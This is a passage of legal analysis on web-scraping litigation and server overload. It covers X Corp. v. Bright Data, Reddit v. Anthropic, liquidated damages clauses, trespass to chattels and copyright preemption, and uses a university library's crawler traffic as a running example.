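Courts enforce a fixed sum in a contract only as an estimate of compensation, so a company cannot use one to punish people. Fortune (2024) nevertheless described the charge as a fine. Under the California test that Judge Wright applied in *Prestige*, the actual damage must be impracticable or extremely difficult to determine, and the sum must be a reasonable attempt to estimate fair compensation. A court considers both the company's reason for imposing the charge and the charge's effect.

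Ticketmaster charged $0.25 for each page request above 1,000 in a day. Wright thought its infrastructure costs were "easily calculable" but lost goodwill and the cost of deterrence were not, so the clause passed the first part of the test. It passed the second largely because the threshold was too high for ordinary customers to reach. The resellers noted that Ticketmaster had charged $10 a page in 2007, but Wright saw the reduction as a sign that the company had tried to be reasonable. He concluded that the clause "appears enforceable" at that stage. The parties later settled, and the case ended in an agreed judgment, *Ticketmaster L.L.C. v. Prestige Entertainment Inc. et al* (2019), without a final ruling on the question.

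Other awards are weaker evidence. Craigslist also charges $0.25 a page above 1,000 a day, according to ConductAtlas' *Liquidated Damages Schedule*. It won $840,000 in liquidated damages in *Craigslist Inc. v. Naturemarket* in 2010, but by default, so nobody argued that the clause was a penalty. Instamotor, a used-car marketplace, agreed to a judgment of more than $5.3 million for breaking Craigslist's terms in a *Stipulated Judgment and Permanent Injunction*.

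X's charge is much lower per item than either of these, and its threshold is much higher, which should help X defend it. But X claims the money "in addition to" its other legal remedies, and a sum added to actual damages looks less like an estimate of them. ConductAtlas' *Liquidated Damages for Excessive Post Access* notes that Texas law governs the contract for users outside the EU and Britain. Texas courts apply a similar test and may also refuse to enforce a sum that turns out to be far greater than the actual loss.

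Wright's remark about infrastructure costs is a problem for a site whose only complaint is server load. If UNC's library had used Ticketmaster's rate, and a single operator bound by the library's terms had sent all 648,861 requests on 4 December 2024, the bill for that day would have been about $162,000. The operator would reply that the library didn't need an estimate because it could add up its staff hours and hosting costs. The library would have to show that the overload also caused harm that is hard to price, such as research its readers could not do while searches were failing.

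## X Corp. v. Bright Data: server overload alleged, accepted as a claim, then tested on evidence

X Corp., which owns the social network X, made server load a large part of its suit against Bright Data. Meta's suit against the same company was about collecting and selling data and barely involved server load. Judge Alsup of the Northern District of California rejected X Corp.'s first account of the load in May 2024 and accepted a fuller one that November, so his two rulings show fairly precisely what a server owner has to allege. X Corp. and Bright Data reported a settlement in principle in June 2025, apparently before any court had weighed the evidence.

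### One sentence about capacity

X sued in July 2023 and added a claim for trespass to chattels four months later. It objected to Bright Data's own scraping and to the tools and proxy connections Bright Data sells to other scrapers. Judge Alsup first held that Bright Data, an Israeli company, had enough contact with California to be sued there, which should encourage site owners dealing with unwanted crawlers from foreign companies.

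In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, Judge Alsup of the Northern District of California dismissed all of X's claims on 9 May 2024. He divided them into claims that Bright Data had improperly used X's computers and claims that it had copied and sold what was on them.

The trespass claim failed because X alleged no facts showing that its servers had been impaired. It repeated the wording of the legal test, alleging harm to the "condition, quality, and value" of its servers, and added only that Bright Data had "diminished the server capacity that X Corp. can devote to its legitimate users". Even on a motion to dismiss, a judge need not accept a conclusion unsupported by facts. X did not say how much capacity it had lost, when, or how the loss had affected users. At the hearing, Judge Alsup asked whether X could tell him that Bright Data was intruding, and X's lawyer replied, "we can't." X knew only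 that Bright Data was selling data that it must have taken from the site.

Alsup also refused to assume that scraping strains a server. A browser may fetch dozens of files to display one page, including images and scripts, while a scraper may need only the file containing the text. A scraper can therefore put less load on the server per page. A site owner has to explain what makes the traffic burdensome, such as its volume, its timing or the pages it requests.

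He did not rule out trespass claims over web requests. He wrote that denial-of-service attacks might qualify, citing a footnote by Judge Chen in the first *hiQ* ruling. But X had alleged only that Bright Data sent requests that X's terms did not allow, and a forbidden request does not by itself impair anything.

The contract claim over access failed for the same reason. California law requires damage for a contract claim, and X had alleged none from the access itself. An owner who sues in contract to avoid the injury requirement in trespass may therefore need much of the same evidence. Bright Data had also argued, as it had against Meta, that it was no longer bound because it had closed its accounts. Alsup thought this made no difference, because Bright Data knew X's terms and kept scraping. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), browsewrap terms bind a consumer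 who has not actually read them only if the notice is conspicuous and the consumer does something, such as clicking a button, that clearly shows agreement. Alsup expected that rule to protect many of X's visitors, but not a sophisticated company that knew what the terms said.

Alsup let X ask to amend its complaint and told it to "plead its best case".

### The figures X added

X's first attempt to amend failed because its lawyers had a conflict of interest. New lawyers filed a much more detailed complaint, and Judge Alsup ruled on it on 26 November 2024, in his second order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (Northern District of California). The figures he relied on were still only X's allegations.

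X alleged that scrapers made up only 3% to 5% of its total traffic, but 10% to 20% at some moments and 99% of requests at some locations on the site. These figures are compatible because X sends different kinds of request to different servers, so one group can be overwhelmed while others sit idle. Suppose a site receives a million requests, 40,000 of them from scrapers. If 29,700 of those scraper requests go to a group of servers that otherwise receives only 300 requests, scrapers make up 4% of the site's traffic and 99% of that group's.

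X also said that each scraper typically made millions more requests than an ordinary user, and that each request was at least as demanding as a person's. As at Wikimedia, scrapers often requested pages that were not in the cache, which X had to fetch from more expensive storage. According to X, individual servers failed intermittently and its users had a "glitchy, lagged" experience. X said it spent over $100 million a year on extra server capacity, 10% to 20% more than it would otherwise need, and that the system would have failed catastrophically without it.

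Bright Data could have checked those last figures against X's accounts. If the extra capacity cost about as much per unit as the rest, X must have been spending at least $500 million a year on servers, excluding the extra capacity, and at least $1 billion if the extra was nearer 10%.

### Why buying servers can count when buying a filter cannot

Bright Data relied on the rule in *Hamidi* that the cost of precautions is not an injury, and argued that the rule also covers the cost of new servers. It said the servers X bought worked, so nothing X owned had been harmed, whatever X's reason for buying them.

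Alsup answered that X had alleged harm to its original servers, whose capacity "did not or would not function" under the scrapers' load. Such a failure is harm to property, and it comes before any spending on new servers. The money X then spent is evidence of how much use of the old servers it had lost, and he called it a "one-to-one measure" of the impairment.

Suppose a group of servers can handle 100 requests a second. At the busiest time, readers send 90 and scrapers add 20, so ten requests a second have to wait or fail. The cost of a filter that keeps the scrapers' requests off the servers is a cost of preventing a trespass. Additional servers would not block the scrapers, which would still use capacity for 20 requests a second, so the owner would be paying to replace the capacity its readers lost.

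In this example the owner needs only 10 more units, because 10 of the original 100 were spare. If it buys 20, a defendant could fairly argue that half the purchase restored capacity nobody was using. "One-to-one" is therefore too generous unless the servers were already full, so a court assessing damages would have to ask how much spare capacity they had.

Alsup still applied the rule about precautions to the money X had also spent on staff and software to stop scrapers, so he did not count it towards the injury. On his reasoning, UNC's library could not base a trespass claim on the cost of its firewall licence, but it could base one on the cost of any extra server capacity it had to rent while the bots were searching its catalogue.

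The reasoning is weakest when an owner buys new servers before the old ones fail. Alsup wrote of property that "is or soon would be functionally impaired", but an impairment that the owner's spending prevented looks much like the circular injury in *Hamidi*. Alsup could answer this objection in X's case because X alleged that some servers had failed even after it bought more. An owner who bought enough capacity to avoid every failure could only predict what would otherwise have happened, which might support an injunction but probably not damages.

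Even so, the ruling partly answers the *Hamidi* dissenters' objection about capacity. If Alsup is right, spending money to keep a site running does not necessarily defeat the owner's claim.

### Traffic that imitates ordinary users

Alsup distinguished *Hamidi* mainly on its facts, because Intel had no evidence that six mailings had impaired its computers, while X alleged repeated failures. Bright Data's stronger precedent was *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2020). WhatsApp had accused NSO, a spyware seller, of sending malicious code through WhatsApp's servers to the phones of people NSO's clients wanted to watch. Judge Hamilton found no trespass to the servers, because NSO's messages imitated normal traffic and relied on the servers working as intended.

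In May, Alsup had cited the NSO case against X. In November he thought the comparison held only until the scraper gained access. NSO's messages and a scraper's requests both have to look ordinary to be let through, but the scraper then behaves unlike any person. X alleged that this behaviour, at scale, impaired its servers until it bought more.

Bright Data replied that X had designed its system for both people and scrapers. People made 99% of the requests for Elon Musk's posts, scrapers made 99% of the requests for his public profile information, and X had said that its architecture was meant to keep the whole system working. Alsup was not persuaded, because without scrapers X would plausibly have used much of the system's equipment for something else, and X said that the system was failing in places anyway.

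### Permission to visit a public site

A trespass also has to be unauthorised. Alsup wrote that alleging a lack of authorisation for a public website "is no formality", because the internet was designed for computers to exchange information with strangers. Bright Data argued that X had implicitly consented to visits like its own, as it did to Google's. X replied that it let Google crawl certain posts and had withdrawn any permission Bright Data ever had.

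X's new allegations about evasion helped it here. Since July 2023, X had shown most of its content only to logged-in users and limited how much any visitor could read. It alleged that nobody could scrape on Bright Data's scale without fake accounts and millions of changing network addresses, and that when it blocked accounts linked to Bright Data, the company immediately returned. Alsup found it plausible that Bright Data knew it was exceeding its permission, since both the terms and the technical limits gave it notice.

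Bypassing a rate limit probably does not violate the CFAA after *hiQ*, but exceeding one after notice may be trespass if the traffic also impairs the server. This makes trespass considerably more useful to the owner of a public catalogue who wants to keep it open to readers but prevent anyone from running half a million searches.

The evasion also mattered to X's claim under California's unfair competition law. In May, Alsup saw nothing inherently deceptive in changing network addresses, which happens whenever someone switches from a home connection to a phone. By November, X had described a system built to make the site treat one visitor as millions of new ones, and Alsup let X pursue its claim that this was a fraudulent business practice.

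The judge was cautious about how far his view of consent extended, describing the subject as "an evolving area of state law". Courts that found no damage had never needed to decide whether a scraper had permission, and courts that found damage had done so early in a case, with little evidence.

### Which claims went forward

| Claim | May 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trespass to chattels | Dismissed: no facts showing impairment | Allowed |
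| Breach of contract and interference with contract, over access | Dismissed: no damage from the access | Allowed |
| Unlawful and fraudulent business practices | Dismissed | Allowed |
| Unfair business practices | Dismissed | Refused |
| All claims over copying and selling posts | Dismissed: preempted | Refused |
| CFAA, CDAFA and section 1201 | Not in the complaint | Allowed, with no ruling on their merits |

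The entry for the computer-misuse claims needs some caution because Bright Data did not oppose them at this stage, planning instead to attack them in a separate motion. Alsup replied that it should have objected "at the first chance" and told it to wait for summary judgment. *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data*, a guest post on a law professor's blog, criticises this as a "bizarre procedural posture", since a party that lets a claim into a lawsuit can normally still argue that it is legally baseless. The order is therefore not authority for the view that scraping X breaks the CFAA.

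X's figures described scrapers in general, and X said that only Bright Data could know how much of the traffic was its own. Bright Data also helped X considerably by not disputing that if X had a claim against scrapers, it had one against Bright Data, and Alsup assumed as much. An owner suing a defendant that disputed this would have to address the defendant's share of the traffic from the start. Neither order contains a rule for dividing responsibility for one overload among several crawlers.

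The interference claim could help site owners who don't know who is crawling their sites. X argued that by selling tools designed to scrape its site, Bright Data had induced customers to breach their own agreements with X. Alsup did not require X to name any customers, because only Bright Data knew who they were. A library flooded with requests through a residential proxy network might use the same theory against the company selling the connections. It would still have to show that some of the customers were bound by its terms, and that the seller knew of those terms and intended to induce a breach. X could point to a product that Bright Data marketed for scraping X, but a library is unlikely to find a company advertising a tool for scraping its catalogue.

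### Why X could not sue over the copying

Alsup treated the copying of posts differently from the load on the servers. In May he held that the Copyright Act preempts X's state-law claims over scraping and selling data, and in November he refused to let X revive them.

The Copyright Act can displace state law in two ways. Section 301(a) expressly preempts claims that protect the same kind of material as copyright through equivalent rights, and courts usually ask whether the state claim requires an extra element that copyright infringement does not. Alsup relied instead on conflict preemption, an implied doctrine under which a state-law claim fails if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. He thought this test better suited to mass-market terms, because a contractual right can differ from copyright and still undermine it.

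X's users own their posts. They give X a non-exclusive licence, which allows it to publish the posts but gives it no right to stop others from copying them. X's terms nevertheless forbade anyone to copy or sell posts except through X's own paid tools. Judge Alsup suggested that X had not taken ownership of the posts because doing so would have jeopardised the federal protections that shield platforms from liability for what their users publish.

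The judge found three conflicts with the Copyright Act. A photographer who posts a picture on X may be happy for others to copy it, but X's claim would let X forbid the copying anyway. The Act also permits fair use without permission or payment, and X would require both. Finally, X wanted to control some material, such as likes, user names and short comments, that Congress left unprotected by copyright and free for anyone to use. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) sets out the same three grounds.

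In November X replied that the Act cannot conflict with claims over material it does not protect, such as lists of followers. Alsup held that the Act can preempt claims even over material it does not protect. He compared X to a historian whose book combines other people's quotations, raw facts and original prose. If a second historian copies only the quotations and facts, the first may feel cheated but has no claim over the copying, however much work it took to collect them. Alsup added that the first historian might have a claim if the second had gained access to the manuscript unlawfully. Judge Whyte had drawn a similar distinction in *eBay* between using the site's computers and copying its listings. This distinction is the most useful part of Alsup's holding for an overloaded site, because a claim over a crawler's requests can survive even if the Act preempts a claim over the copying.

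Alsup left an exception for state laws that serve some interest outside copyright, such as privacy. X tried to use it, pointing out that once Bright Data had copied a post, X could no longer make sure it was deleted if the user asked. But X was not suing to enforce anyone's privacy rights. It sold the same data itself, and Alsup had written in May that X was "happy to allow the extraction and copying" as long as someone paid.

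### How far the preemption holding reaches

Law firms treated the May decision as important, as in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Blockbuster Ruling*. Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use* says it matters to the many companies whose terms now forbid scraping to train generative AI. *Elon Musk's Gifts to Web Scrapers*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the opinion opens with the Ninth Circuit's warning in *hiQ* about "information monopolies", and observes that a large company trying to stop scraping is "in for a bad day" when a judge starts with that paragraph. The law firm Proskauer reported the ruling in *California Court Issues Another Noteworthy Decision Dismissing Breach of Contract* (2024) and disclosed that it represented Bright Data both here and against Meta.

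The main objection to the holding comes from older cases. Skadden calls the holding broad and contrasts it with decisions such as *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that restricted the use of a telephone directory sold on disc. The court reasoned that a contract does not create a private version of copyright, because it binds only the people who agree to it, while copyright binds everyone.

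Alsup answered that two companies may bargain away their rights under copyright law, but X imposed the same terms on hundreds of millions of people, which comes close to binding the world. He also pointed out that the *ProCD* judges had not promised to enforce every contract.

The judge's answer is persuasive about X's terms as a whole, but less persuasive as applied to Bright Data. In the same opinion, he said that many visitors would never be bound by X's browsewrap terms, and he held Bright Data to them because it was a sophisticated company that knew what they said. A contract enforced only against such companies looks less like a right against the world. But X wrote its terms for everyone, and letting it enforce them against anyone who had read them would discourage a great deal of lawful copying.

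The holding does not bind other judges, and Alsup acknowledged that the Ninth Circuit had not decided the question. The holding also depends partly on X's position as a licensee. A museum that owns the copyright in its photographs would not override anyone else's wishes by restricting copies, so the first of the three conflicts would not arise. The other two might remain, particularly for a library catalogue, which consists mostly of facts. On this reasoning, a numerical limit on searches is safer than a restriction on copying, because it protects the server without controlling how the information is used.

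### The counterclaims and the settlement

Bright Data brought antitrust counterclaims, alleging that X had used its terms of service to monopolise public data, partly to help Musk's AI company xAI and its chatbot, Grok. *X Loses Bid To Toss Data Scraper's Antitrust Counterclaims* (Varona, 2025) describes the alleged monopoly as covering a national market in "public-square data". On 18 April 2025 Alsup largely denied X's motion to dismiss the counterclaims, as Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025) reports.

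Part of the antitrust argument concerned a term against "facilitation". MLex's *X Corp. must face US antitrust claims in data-scraping case, judge rules* (2025) reports that Alsup found the term barred X's data customers, and any other X user, from ever buying from a business that scrapes the public posts X displays but does not own. X had added similar wording to its terms after it sued Bright Data, and in May 2024 Alsup had declined to let X sue over a promise written during the lawsuit. A similar term now supported Bright Data's claims against X. The ruling established only that Bright Data's allegations, if true, could amount to an antitrust violation. But it is a warning to large platforms that a contract broad enough to shut out scrapers may look like a way to shut out competitors. A library that limits traffic to keep its catalogue open has little reason to worry about this.

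Two months later, on 23 June 2025, Law360's *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* case page reported that the judge had stayed the case because the parties had reached a settlement in principle and were "working diligently" to complete it.

Authors Alliance gave a different ending in January 2026, writing that a federal court had "recently granted summary judgment" against X because X could not show that scraping public data had caused any actual damage, and that both the contract and trespass claims had failed for this reason. It gave no date for the ruling, and a recent ruling is hard to reconcile with a settlement reported half a year earlier. The description closely resembles Alsup's dismissal of May 2024, which was based on the absence of any alleged damage. It may also draw on the summary judgment that Bright Data won against Meta. Unless an order comes to light, the case can't be cited as a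 finding that Bright Data left X's servers unharmed or that X's evidence fell short. It also can't be cited as a finding that scrapers cost X $100 million a year.

### What X would have had to prove

At summary judgment, X could no longer have relied on its complaint. It would have needed server logs showing when particular machines failed and which requests they were handling at the time. Overall averages would have weakened its case because scrapers made up only 3% to 5% of its traffic, so the logs would have had to be broken down by server group and hour. A smaller site has the same problem if it records only total visits.

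X would then have had to connect those requests to Bright Data. X said that only Bright Data knew its share, and once the complaint survived, X could demand the company's records. Those might have shown which pages Bright Data requested and when, and how much traffic its customers sent through its proxies. But Meta had the same power to demand documents and still failed to show that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. If the records had shown that Bright Data did only a small fraction of the scraping, X would have had to argue that a small fraction was enough to impair a server, or that Bright Data was responsible for what its customers did with its tools.

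X would also have had to show why it bought the servers. Companies also buy servers because they expect more users, launch a new product or replace old machines, and a $100 million bill does not show the reason. The best evidence would be written requests from engineers, made at the time, for more capacity because scrapers had overloaded a particular part of the system. An estimate prepared later for the lawsuit would be open to the objection that defeated eBay's figures, that it merely assigned the defendant a share of what the owner would have spent anyway.

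X has also had difficulty with damages in another case. When the Ninth Circuit heard its appeal over the research group that had scraped its posts, one judge questioned its claim for contract damages, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. Those damages depended on advertisers' decisions, which are much harder to connect with a scraper than the server overload X alleged against Bright Data.

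The logs at UNC's library contain better evidence of impairment than X's complaint does. But the library could not have written the rest of that complaint because, unlike X, it did not know whom to sue.

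## Reddit v. Anthropic: contract and trespass claims against a company that trains AI

On 4 June 2025, Reddit, which runs one of the largest discussion sites on the internet, sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint accused Anthropic of copying users' posts to train its models. Reddit brought five claims under California law, but none for copyright infringement or under the CFAA. Most of the litigation has been about whether federal copyright law preempts the state claims.

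### Visits after Anthropic said it had stopped

Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. It requires licensees to use its Compliance API, which automatically notifies them when a user deletes a post so that they can delete it too. Anthropic has no licence. In its *Motion to Remand* (2025), which repeats the main allegations of its complaint, Reddit says Anthropic had trained on Reddit posts by December 2021. In a research paper from that month, Anthropic's staff used votes on Reddit comments to teach a model which of two comments people prefer, and listed more than fifty of the site's forums as having the best data. The paper is strong evidence that Anthropic used the posts, but weaker evidence that it crawled Reddit, because a company can get old posts from someone else's archive without accessing Reddit's servers.

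Reddit also quoted Claude's statement that its training had included some Reddit data. McCarthy (2025), in *Reddit Challenges Anthropic's Scraping to Create Generative AI Models*, asked ChatGPT the same question and got a similar answer. Neither answer is strong evidence, since a chatbot may just be repeating text about itself.

In July 2024, after Reddit's chief executive complained publicly, an Anthropic spokesperson said that Reddit had been on the company's block list since mid-May. Reddit says its audit logs show that Anthropic's bots accessed its content more than 100,000 times in the months that followed. The Star's *Reddit sues AI startup Anthropic for allegedly using data without permission* (2025) says the bots "accessed or tried to access" the content, so Reddit may have blocked some of the attempts.

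Reddit bases its contract claim on its user agreement, which forbids scraping and commercial use without permission, as well as automated access that could "overburden" the service. In case the court finds no contract, Reddit also claims unjust enrichment, arguing that Anthropic took for free what its competitors pay for. Reddit claims interference with contract because Anthropic allegedly made it harder for Reddit to keep its promises to users, especially about deleted posts. It also claims trespass to its servers. Its last claim, under California's unfair competition law, is based on the alleged trespass and interference, and on Anthropic's statement that it had stopped crawling Reddit.

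### What 100,000 visits amount to

Reddit uses content delivery networks that cache its pages and charge by the amount of data they send, so every bot request adds to its bill. Reddit also says that large-scale scraping "can degrade service quality" for human users by taking up server resources.

The billing arrangement lets Reddit point to extra spending, which eBay could not do, but the amount is probably small. If each visit delivered two megabytes and Reddit paid ten cents a gigabyte, 100,000 visits would have cost it $20. Anthropic could also argue that any trespass was to the delivery network's machines, not Reddit's.

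The volume is low beside the other overloads and alleged overloads on record.

| Site | Automated traffic | Time to reach 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| QVC, 2014 | Up to 36,000 requests a minute, as alleged | Under 3 minutes at that rate |
| UNC library catalogue, 2024 | 648,861 requests in one day | Under 4 hours |
| eBay, 1999–2000 | About 100,000 requests a day | One day |
| Reddit, 2024–2025 | More than 100,000 visits after July 2024, as alleged | Up to about 11 months |

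X's complaint against Bright Data is harder to compare because it relied on percentages, putting scrapers at 3% to 5% of total traffic. The 100,000 visits to Reddit, spread evenly over the months before the lawsuit, come to a little over 300 a day. Reddit has more than 100 million daily users, so if each opened only one page a day, Anthropic's share would be about three requests in a million.

McCarthy complained that Reddit had not tried to say whether its capacity had fallen by 20% or by .00002%. If Reddit's users each open fifteen pages a day, Anthropic's average share of requests is almost exactly .00002%. Reddit may have a better case than this suggests, because an average can hide short bursts and the 100,000 visits leave out anything Anthropic collected before its July statement, but Reddit would have to plead that case. In the key sentence of its complaint, Reddit alleges that Anthropic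 "diminished the server capacity and functioning" available to legitimate users, which is very close to the sentence Judge Alsup had rejected in X's complaint a year earlier.

Reddit added that the harm would grow if the scraping were "continued or replicated unchecked". eBay won its injunction on the same theory. Google and OpenAI are likely imitators, since they would have less reason to pay Reddit for access if Anthropic could crawl for free. But Reddit would then mainly lose licence fees, and under *Hamidi* that loss is not an injury to a server.

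### Section 301 and the extra element

Section 301 of the Copyright Act prevents states from creating their own versions of copyright. Courts find a claim preempted only if the work is the kind of thing copyright covers and the state-law right the plaintiff asserts is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy, adapt, distribute or display a work.

Most disputes are about whether the state-law claim is equivalent to a copyright claim. It survives if the plaintiff must prove an extra element that copyright infringement does not require, and that element changes the nature of the claim. If a state made it unlawful to copy a photograph out of spite, the plaintiff would have to prove spite, but the wrong would still be the copying, so the claim would very likely fail. By contrast, if a museum admits a visitor who has promised not to use a flash, and the visitor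 uses one, the museum's claim is about the broken promise and would be the same even if the photograph had not come out.

Reddit cited decisions from several federal appeals courts that treat a contractual promise as an extra element. It acknowledged that the Sixth Circuit makes an exception when the only promise is not to copy. The Ninth Circuit had also held, in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), that the Copyright Act did not preempt a game company's terms against playing with bots. Trespass to chattels is even easier to distinguish from copyright because the owner must prove harm to a machine.

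McCarthy thought the Act should nevertheless preempt Reddit's contract, unjust-enrichment and unfair-competition claims because the dispute is fundamentally about the use of content. He cited *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), in which the Second Circuit held that a lyrics website could not use its terms of service to sue Google for copying its transcriptions. He considered the interference claim Reddit's strongest because it concerns duties to users.

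### Anthropic's attempt to move the case

Anthropic moved the case to federal court on 3 July 2025. A defendant can normally do this only if the parties are from different states or the plaintiff's own claims arise under federal law. Both companies are based in San Francisco, and Reddit had brought only state-law claims. Anthropic planned to raise a federal defence, but that was not enough, because a plaintiff may choose which claims to bring.

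Anthropic relied on an exception called complete preemption, which applies when a federal statute displaces an area of state law so thoroughly that judges treat the plaintiff's claim as federal from the start. Reddit pointed out that the Supreme Court had recognised the exception for only three statutes, on labour relations, employee benefits and bank interest. The Ninth Circuit had not decided whether the Copyright Act also qualifies, and trial judges in the circuit had been using the two-part test from section 301 of that Act to decide.

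Anthropic argued in its notice of removal that the contract, unjust-enrichment and interference claims, and parts of the unfair-competition claim, were not "qualitatively different" from copyright claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025). It did not make this argument about the trespass claim, and Reddit says it accepted that copyright law does not preempt that claim. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) therefore overstates Anthropic's argument by saying it called all five claims preempted.

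Mediation on 1 August 2025 failed, and at the end of that month Reddit asked the federal court to send the case back to state court. Anthropic replied that Reddit's "mere labels" could not change what the suit was really about, in a brief quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*. Both sides had practical reasons to care whether the claims were treated as contract or copyright. Reddit does not own its users' posts, so it would find it difficult to bring a copyright suit over them. Anthropic would like to argue fair use, but that is a defence to copyright infringement, not to breach of contract (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*).

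### Judge Thompson's order, claim by claim

Judge Trina Thompson heard the motion to remand on 24 March 2026, after issuing a tentative order in Reddit's favour. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Primed to Remand Reddit's Anthropic AI Scraping Suit* (2026) reports that she pressed Anthropic's lawyer on his argument that scraping is equivalent to copying. He agreed that the user agreement allows bots onto the site but prohibits scraping. Her final order, entered on 30 March, returned the case to state court in San Francisco.

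Anthropic won the first part of the test. Thompson thought Reddit's collection of posts, comments and votes was the kind of work copyright covers, citing the Ninth Circuit's remark in *Best Carpet Values* that commercial websites are copyrightable. But she found that every claim included an extra element.

On the contract claim, Thompson relied on terms that restrict how visitors may access the site and protect its "technical infrastructure" from impairment, duties that copyright law does not impose. A library whose terms limit the rate of searches could make the same argument, probably with more force, since Reddit's terms also control what visitors do with the posts afterwards. Thompson allowed Reddit's entire contract claim to proceed, whereas Judge Alsup had allowed X's contract claim over access but not its contract claim over copying.

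For unjust enrichment, the extra element was how Anthropic allegedly obtained the posts. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) quotes the judge as citing allegations that Anthropic bypassed technical safeguards, broke contractual limits on access and misrepresented its compliance. This is the least convincing part of the order. Those allegations describe wrongful conduct, but under this claim Reddit is seeking what Anthropic gained by using the posts, which looks very much like a royalty.

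Thompson resolved the trespass claim on the same reasoning as the unjust enrichment claim. She also named "technical trespass and server impairment" among the violations from which Reddit's claims arose. Her conclusion on trespass seems right, but Anthropic had not disputed the point, so she did not need to consider whether 100,000 visits could impair servers as large as Reddit's. Impairment is the element that separates the trespass claim from copyright, but Reddit has alleged fewer facts for it than for any other element.

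The interference claim survived because it concerned privacy. Reddit had promised users some control over their posts, including after deletion, and copyright's exclusive rights do not protect that interest. According to Crowell & Moring, Thompson accepted that copyright law can preempt interference claims when the plaintiff seeks only to recover for copying.

California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and Thompson found an extra element under each heading. The alleged trespass and interference were unlawful, and taking Reddit's data gave Anthropic an unfair advantage. For fraud, she pointed to the allegation that Anthropic said publicly that it honours robots.txt but ignored Reddit's file. A site with a robots.txt file but no contract to enforce might use the fraud argument against a company that has made the same public promise.

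### An order about which court

Parts of the order read like a judgment against Anthropic. In passages Rijo quotes, Thompson wrote that "the Court finds that Anthropic and Reddit are contractually bound" by the user agreement, and that Reddit "has met its burden of proof" on interference. Neither statement can be a finding of fact in the ordinary sense, because a judge deciding a motion to remand looks at the complaint and the notice of removal. No witness had testified, and Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations. Its lawyer made this point at the hearing when he called the contract "an allegation of a bargain". Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) used the more careful phrase "alleged violations".

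Anthropic also had the burden of proof. A federal judge must send a case back to state court if there is any doubt about the right to remove it, so Thompson could have ruled for Reddit even if she had thought preemption was a close question. She rejected preemption only as a basis for federal jurisdiction, although Crowell & Moring present the claims as having survived preemption.

Anthropic could still raise preemption as an ordinary defence in state court in San Francisco. In *Kircher v. Putnam Funds Trust* (2006), the US Supreme Court said that a state court is free to reject the reasoning of the federal judge who sent it a case, partly because the losing side usually cannot appeal such an order. Thompson's remand also left the state court to consider conflict preemption, the doctrine Alsup had used against X. Reddit had argued that Alsup's ruling was irrelevant because conflict preemption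 can never justify moving a case to federal court.

### The hearing on the demurrer

In a demurrer filed in June 2026, Anthropic argued that Reddit was trying to enforce rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those in the Copyright Act, as quoted in MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026). The wording covers both preemption under section 301 and conflict preemption. Anthropic also argued that Reddit had not alleged enough facts to support any of its claims.

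Judge Harold Kahn heard both sides for nearly two hours on 12 August. According to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026), Anthropic argued that the claims were all based on copying publicly available posts. Reddit answered that Anthropic had also violated the site's privacy policies and other obligations about how companies may use people's data. In *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, Miller (2026) thought Kahn seemed receptive to the privacy argument, but Kahn gave no sign of how he would rule. The hearing is the last known step in the case, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

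Reddit can answer conflict preemption better than X could by relying on privacy, the exception Judge Alsup left open. Like X, Reddit sells its users' posts, but it requires licensees to use a deletion feed, and one of its claims is based on its promises to users. The privacy argument does not affect the trespass claim, which depends on what happened to the servers.

The argument that Reddit's complaint lacks facts threatens the trespass claim more than preemption does, and it also threatens the contract claim. Eric Goldman, commenting on the same blog post as McCarthy, had to scroll and search Reddit's home page to find the link to the user agreement, and he dismissed the idea that such a browsewrap could bind Anthropic. He mentioned arguments that Reddit might add, including that Anthropic's employees accepted the terms when they opened their own Reddit accounts. If Kahn sustains the demurrer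 for lack of facts, he will probably let Reddit amend, and Reddit could then describe which servers slowed down and when, as X did.

McCarthy found it unusual that Reddit sued in state court, since nearly all the major scraping precedents come from the federal court in the same city. A state-court ruling could matter more for server owners than another federal one, because if either side appeals from a final judgment, the state Court of Appeal could decide how *Hamidi* applies to a crawler. Federal judges have so far had to predict how state courts would apply it.

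### Courts that found unjust enrichment preempted

A federal judge in New York reached the opposite result on unjust enrichment in Reddit's separate suit against Perplexity, an AI search company, and SerpApi, a scraping company. Mealey's *Judge* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Reddit's unjust-enrichment and unfair-competition claims as preempted, even though it accepted that Reddit had adequately alleged that the defendants evaded technical measures. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes how the judge let Reddit pursue the evasion under section 1201 instead. In the Anthropic case, the alleged bypassing of safeguards was a large part of why the unjust-enrichment claim survived before Judge Thompson.

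The difference comes partly from the stage each case had reached. The New York judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where preemption is a defence on the merits and Reddit had no presumption in its favour. The facts also differ, because Reddit accused the New York defendants of taking its posts from Google's search results, which put no load on Reddit's servers.

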